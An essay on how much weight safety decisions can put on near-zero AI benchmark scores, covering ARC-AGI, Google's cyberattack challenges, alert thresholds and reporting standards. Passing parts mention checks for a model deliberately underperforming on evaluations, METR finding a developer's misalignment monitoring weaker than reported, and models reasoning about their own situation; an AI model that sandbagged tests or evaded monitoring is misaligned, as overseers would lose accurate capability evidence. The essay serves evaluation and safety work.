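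The systems that ended this second near-zero still used reasoning models, like the o3 that scored 3%, rather than a new kind of model. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Later that month, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by running GPT-5.2 inside its own system, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

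ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and gets no instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. The score measures efficiency. For each level an agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The testers stop an agent that uses five times as many actions as people do.

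Under these rules, an agent that finished every level of every game but took nearly five times as many actions as people would score only about 4%. One that finished only the first levels at that pace would score about 0.27%. At launch, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they probably completed little beyond the first levels, which even random play sometimes solves.

Here are the scores of some leading models on all three versions, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

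| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | – | – |
| o3, released version (May 2025) | 53% | 3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Six weeks later, GPT-6 had an almost perfect score.

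### How much of the third zero was memory

In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only what it writes in its reply each turn and loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that this explained GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of letting the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

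ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and gives the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the model's reasoning made far more difference to its score than raising the effort setting. The model scored higher at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning kept than at the highest setting without it. The pattern has continued with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, below Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

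But the set-up does not explain everything, because OpenAI's best score in the standard set-up rose from 0.2% with GPT-5.4 in March to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. The models improved greatly, and the loss of memory hid part of that improvement.

Purpose-built software had an even larger effect. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold. The zero in the first game came from the set-up, while the zeros in the second are better evidence of a limit in the model, though a different scaffold might have raised that score too.

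In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% in ARC Prize's set-up. The public games are easier than the private ones, and a scaffold's designers can study them, so the gain on unfamiliar games might be smaller.

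The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general settings open to every user are fair, while software built for the benchmark is not. That rule is sensible for measuring general intelligence, but an evaluator who wants to know whether anyone could make a model do something dangerous has to count results obtained with either, because an attacker can build software for a single purpose.

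Some methods did not need a language model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the states of a game and searches them systematically, without training. On an early preview of the games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, many more than the language models of the time did.

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that efficiency might be a lasting barrier, because AI systems might finish the games but would need many more actions than people. But GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

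Training on similar puzzles may still explain some of the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, and that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles for training. It therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

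### What a model can't compute in one pass

Theory gives a reason to expect some barriers for a language model that answers directly. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many tokens at once, but it can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 100 layers therefore performs about 100 rounds of calculation before it produces the next token. Wider layers let it do more in each round but don't add rounds.

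Some tasks seem to need many more rounds than that. For example, there is generally no known way to find out what a computer program will output after a million steps without running all of them in order. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute, in one pass, only what a circuit of fixed depth can. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means such a transformer cannot do many step-by-step tasks in one pass once the input is long enough, even with more training data.

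Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 further passes, each able to build on the last. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Their result does not guarantee that training will find such a transformer.

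The theory does not rule out a model doing long multiplication in one go, although it looks like another task of this kind because people do it step by step. A model that must give the answer immediately usually fails. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 400 single-digit products, plus the carrying and adding, but a circuit of fixed depth can compute all the products at the same time and then add them up.

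Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber showed in 2024 that training was the obstacle to multiplying large numbers without written steps. They first trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps from its training examples. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training, it could not get beyond four digits. An evaluator who had seen only ordinarily trained models fail might have concluded that the architecture was the barrier.

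Written steps bring back compounding errors. If a model gets each of the 400 products right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets them all right only 2% of the time. At 99.9% per product, that rises to 67%. With a calculator, the model avoids both the long calculation and its errors.

### Who can remove a barrier

The zeros in these examples have causes in different places, and some are much easier to remove than others.

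| Where the barrier lies | Example | Who can remove it without a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Running a long program in one pass | Nobody, but a user can avoid it by letting the model write out steps |
| Training | Nine-digit multiplication without written steps | The developer, by training the model further; users too, if they can download it |
| Set-up: tools, memory or information | Games that a model solves only if it keeps its reasoning | Any user who controls the software around the model |
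| World: physical skill or materials | Growing a virus in a laboratory | Neither the developer nor the user by changing software; it takes skilled people, equipment and supplies |

A barrier in the set-up is the least durable kind. Someone can remove it from a released model in an afternoon, as OpenAI did by changing two settings. The set-up also includes the information the model has. If a model fails to attack a network only because it doesn't know the layout, an insider can remove that barrier by supplying a map.

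Training barriers take more work to remove, but often less than building a new model. For example, test-time training raised ARC-AGI scores with a little extra training on each puzzle. Anyone with enough computing power can do this if the developer has published the model's parameters; otherwise, the developer controls who may do it.

A better answer from the model may not remove a barrier in the world. A novice with a perfect written protocol can still contaminate a cell culture, and a supplier can still refuse to sell a restricted material. Better models may remove part of the skill barrier, for example by examining photographs of a failed experiment and explaining what went wrong. The supply barrier doesn't depend on the model in the same way. Novices in a real laboratory can therefore keep failing through several generations of models, even as the models' advice improves. Their failures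 are evidence about the whole situation, including their skills and access to materials, rather than about the model alone.

Evaluators can often identify the barrier by changing one thing at a time. If a model succeeds once it has notes, tools or a hint, the barrier was in the set-up. If it fails with all of these but succeeds after fine-tuning, the barrier was in the training. If it still fails after both kinds of change, the cause could be the architecture, but it may also be that nobody has yet found the right tool or training data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with and without a scaffold, and any of these causes could explain that result because the comparison covered only one scaffold and no fine-tuning.

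### What is still near zero

By late 2026, the leading models no longer scored near zero on any version of ARC-AGI, but many smaller models still scored very low on the third version, according to scores from ARC Prize.

| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | October 2026 | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |
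| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |

Scores on the older versions are limited evidence about whether these models face a barrier. They show that the models can solve unfamiliar puzzles, which the language models of 2020 to 2024 mostly could not, but they do not reliably predict scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are almost level on the first two versions and 70 points apart on the third. Part of that gap could again be due to memory, because the listed scores can come from different set-ups, and those for some leading models come from set-ups that keep the model's reasoning.

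Scores from one developer's successive models give a better indication. On ARC-AGI-3, Grok 4.5 scored 0.32% in July 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 2.11% in August and Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. Each increase was about five- to sevenfold. The first score rounds to 0%, and it came two months before a score of 10%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash also rose, from 3.3% in September to 5.8% in an October version.

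For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. Unlike the score, this comparison can distinguish a model that never understands the rules from one that understands them but plans badly.

In late 2026, the leading models fail most clearly on work that a computer can't easily grade. In November, METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on Epoch's own work met its standard for an employee. This fits what *ARC-AGI-3* predicts, that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. If that is correct, the barrier is in training, and developers could lower it by finding a reliable way to grade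 such work. Neither result comes with a published finer score across model generations, so it is too early to tell whether the models face a barrier or are just far from succeeding.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. Models will probably score low at first, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current models do badly. Models took five years to first score above 85% on the first version, at most 15 months on the second, and less than six months on the third.

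## How much weight can a safety decision put on a zero?

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows if its zero score reflects a lasting limit. Since 2025, Google has published results from one set of cybersecurity challenges alongside several release decisions. These publications show how quickly a near-zero score rose and what Google concluded from the next zero.

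### From 0 of 12 to 11 of 12

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a cyberattack AI could make faster or easier. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages that required the most time or skill. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges from an outside company, including 12 hard ones.

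The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports that the model solved none of the hard challenges. A later version reports one solved. Either result fits the paper's conclusion that current AI mainly helps attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities. The first version reports 1,270 runs, or about 25 per challenge. After 25 failures, the true success rate on a challenge could be as high as 11%.

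Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results of later models on the same 12 challenges. A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Hard challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 to 30 | 0 or 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 50 to 200 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 75 | 11 of 12 |

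Within eight months of the paper's first version, a Gemini model could solve almost all the hard challenges. Some of the early rise may come from extra attempts. A model with a 1% success rate on a challenge would solve it at least once in 22% of tests with 25 attempts, and in 63% of tests with 100. Extra attempts can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts per challenge. But Gemini 3 Pro had longer attempts and more tools, including web search.

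Google acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison, and says it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately. That is the right priority for a release decision, but it makes the trend harder to interpret. Running an older model on a few challenges with the new tools would show how much of the rise came from the set-up.

### A new zero on a harder set

Google had expected the 12 challenges to become too easy, so it developed 13 harder ones with the same company. Each simulates a whole attack, in which an agent might have to study the target, exploit a flaw, map the internal network and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish.

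Google called these results preliminary, but wrote that they confirmed Gemini 3 Pro was below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyberattacks. A CCL is the level at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if the developer took no precautions. Google judged the model acceptable to release and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

"Confirmed" is too strong for this evidence. If the model made 75 attempts at each new challenge, its success rate on any one of them could still be up to 3.9%. Google gives 75 as the general figure for Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't say whether it applies to the new set. Thirteen attacks are also a small sample. Even if they fairly represented realistic attacks, the model might have been able to solve up to 21% of them.

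Google checked its tests for faults. Staff sampled transcripts, and an automated review looked for 12 kinds of failure, such as tool errors. Neither people nor software found the model underperforming on purpose. These checks make it less likely that a broken test explains the zero.

A larger problem is that the challenges test whether a model can carry out an attack alone, while the CCL concerns how much it helps a human attacker. A criminal group could have a skilled member do the one stage the model can't and use the model for the rest. Google treats partial automation as a way for AI to make attacks cheaper. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, which test individual bottlenecks, so it might have given such a group considerable help while scoring 0 of 13.

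The next model came three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's cyber capabilities had increased again but were still below the CCL. It gives no score on either set of challenges, so readers can't tell whether the zero had changed.

By October 2026, Google was more cautious about access. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the company first offered its new model, Argon, to selected cyber defenders. Restricting access still works as a safeguard when a model is capable of harm. The rollout does not by itself show that Argon had reached the CCL.

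### Alert thresholds

Developers need to prepare before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google therefore sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL). According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold should warn the company that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two levels a safety buffer.

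According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro document, if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. If a model crosses the threshold, Google studies how close it is to the CCL and plans a response, which usually includes safeguards. If the model still seems far from the CCL, Google may adjust the threshold instead.

An alert threshold lets a developer use a test of its current model to make a claim about later ones. But Google's assumption applies only while models remain below the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyberattack threshold in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were also above it, so Google has had to judge directly whether each new model has reached the CCL. The score of 0 of 13 is evidence about Gemini 3 Pro alone, and it can't show how close that model was to the CCL.

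Changing a threshold can also make progress hard to follow. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro fell below the revised threshold. The revision may be an improvement, but the result doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro contains less knowledge about these weapons than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

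Other developers face similar choices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, and that setting and testing thresholds is difficult.

### How large the margin should be

The margin has to cover everything that could bring a model to the dangerous level before the next test. The developer will train better models, and users may find better tools for the present one or run it with larger budgets. On the logistic scale used for ability estimates,

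alert threshold = d − (r × t) − g

where d is the dangerous level, r is the expected progress per year, t is the time in years until the next test, and g is the expected gain from better tools and larger budgets.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it completes a simulated attack in 50% of attempts, a success rate that is 0 on this scale. Models gain 2.6 units a year, the middle rate among the three benchmarks that started near zero. The next test is in six months, so progress would add 1.3 units by then, and better tools would add 1 more. The alert threshold is then 0 − 1.3 − 1 = −2.3, or a success rate of 9.1%. From there, six months of progress would raise the success rate to 27%, and better tools would then raise it to 50%.

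To show that a model is below this threshold, an evaluator needs an upper bound under 9.1%, which takes 32 straight failures. The results under other assumptions are below.

| Time to next test | Gain from tools and budgets | Alert threshold | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 unit | 16% | 18 |
| 6 months | 1 unit | 9.1% | 32 |
| 12 months | 1 unit | 2.7% | 112 |
| 6 months | 3.8 units | 0.6% | 493 |

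The last row assumes the same gain that GPT-4 Turbo made when a better scaffold raised its score from 5% to 71%. An evaluator who has already tried the best available scaffold can assume a smaller gain and needs far fewer attempts. Google takes this approach in its framework and tries to test each model with the tools and computing power that others are likely to use.

Which success rate counts as dangerous matters as much. An attacker who can easily retry might need only a 10% success rate. At that level, with tests every six months and a 1-unit gain from tools, the alert threshold would be 1.1%, and an evaluator would need 271 failures in a row.

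The formula's weakest point is its assumption of steady progress. One group of Google's tests measures whether a model can work out and use facts about its own situation. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 such challenges. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. At 2.6 units a year, three months of progress would raise a model's success rate only from 50% to 66%. If an ability depends on a skill that models acquire suddenly, no margin based on average progress will be reliable.

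The time between models can also be much shorter than the interval in the formula. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work on Argon on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a new model as Google's strongest yet, with improved cybersecurity skills. A developer that tested only every six months could miss several such releases. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and sometimes for later versions whose capabilities have risen materially.

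### Why inability evidence expires

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

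METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a judgement about capabilities in general, and no single test score decided it. But like a zero, it can go out of date as models improve, even if nobody made a mistake. The claim about July was already three months old when METR published its review. AISI found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, which means a 30% rise in three months.

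Safeguards need retesting too, but a more capable model does not automatically defeat them. Once a model can cause the harm, the developer can no longer rely on inability to keep the risk low and has to rely on alignment and monitoring, which are the parts METR found unconvincing. The developer therefore needs adequate safeguards ready by the time the inability evidence expires.

### What a report of a zero should contain

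A decision-maker needs six details beyond a score of "0 of 13" to judge how strong the result is and how long it is likely to hold. Google's documents for two successive models give few of these details for cyberattacks.

| Detail | What it shows | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 harder challenges | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Whether the test could have missed rare successes | General figure of 75, not confirmed for this set | Not given |
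| Upper bound | How high the true success rate could be | Not given | Not given |
| Budget and tools | Whether the set-up held the model back | Tools listed; exact limit on attempt length not given | Not given |
| Best partial result | How far the model got | Not given | Not given |
| Results of earlier models | How fast models are improving | Given only for the 12 older challenges | Described as an increase, without figures |
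| Retest date | When the evidence expires | General rules, no date | Regular testing, no date |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro document refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more details, but that older report can't contain the new model's results. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi similarly complained that Google gave only a quick summary of these tests.

Google has since published much more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on how testers drew out the model's abilities, tests by outside organisations, and deliberate underperformance. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that some developers published numerical results with human baselines, while others gave minimal details and no numbers.

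Fuller reporting is practical, because AISI already does much of it. Its 2026 reports on "The Last Ones" gave the number of attempts, the token cap, the average number of steps completed and the results of earlier models. Readers could calculate the upper bound from these figures.

Of the six details, the best partial result is the most serious omission for the 13 harder challenges. A model that fails only at the last stage of an attack needs to be retested much sooner than one that never gets past the first. Each challenge has several stages, so Google could count the completed stages from the transcripts without running new tests.

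A useful report, with invented figures, might state that a model failed all 75 attempts at each of 13 attacks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so its success rate on any one attack is probably below 3.9%. It might add that the model's best attempt completed six of nine stages, compared with four for the previous model, and that the developer will repeat the test within three months, or sooner if it trains a stronger model or a better scaffold appears. A developer would have to record most of these figures anyway to run the test properly.

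Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep details private, since a full transcript of a nearly successful attack could help an attacker. Publishing the number of attempts and the token budget carries little such risk. An outside reviewer can examine material that is too sensitive to publish, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

### A cheap screen or false assurance?

Some evaluators would use zeros on hard tasks to screen models. If a model fails every attempt, the developer does not pay for expert studies and laboratory trials, and tests again soon. Google's framework works partly this way. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, and staff may run lighter tests on later versions.

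Such a screen would cost only about $4,200 for 32 attempts at each of 13 attacks, based on the average of roughly $10 per run in AISI's cyber tests. Frequent testing limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

The opposing view is that a zero can give false assurance and should never be the only evidence in a safety argument. One reason is Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests can't set an upper limit on ability. A reader who sees "0 of 13" next to "CCL not reached" may also mistake the zero for a measure of how far the model is from being dangerous.

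Which view is right depends largely on whether the harm requires the skill that the model lacks. Google's multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry cover the type of information an attacker would need, though knowing it is not enough to cause harm. A low score is therefore evidence of safety, but a high score proves little. Success on a test of a whole cyberattack would be alarming, but a model that fails might still help a person with parts of the attack.

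Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure on nearly all the older hard challenges was better evidence of inability than Gemini 3 Pro's zero on the newer, harder ones, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also could not do most of the separate tasks that hold attackers back. Gemini 3 Pro could do almost all of those tasks, so its zero was not strong enough evidence to justify a release without safeguards. Google was therefore right to keep its safeguards in place.

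Frequent review helps only if the developer can act on the results. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad retest result, but it can't recall a model whose parameters people have already downloaded. The margin for an open-weight release would have to cover all later improvements in tools and fine-tuning for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and a zero on a hard test can't establish a margin that large.
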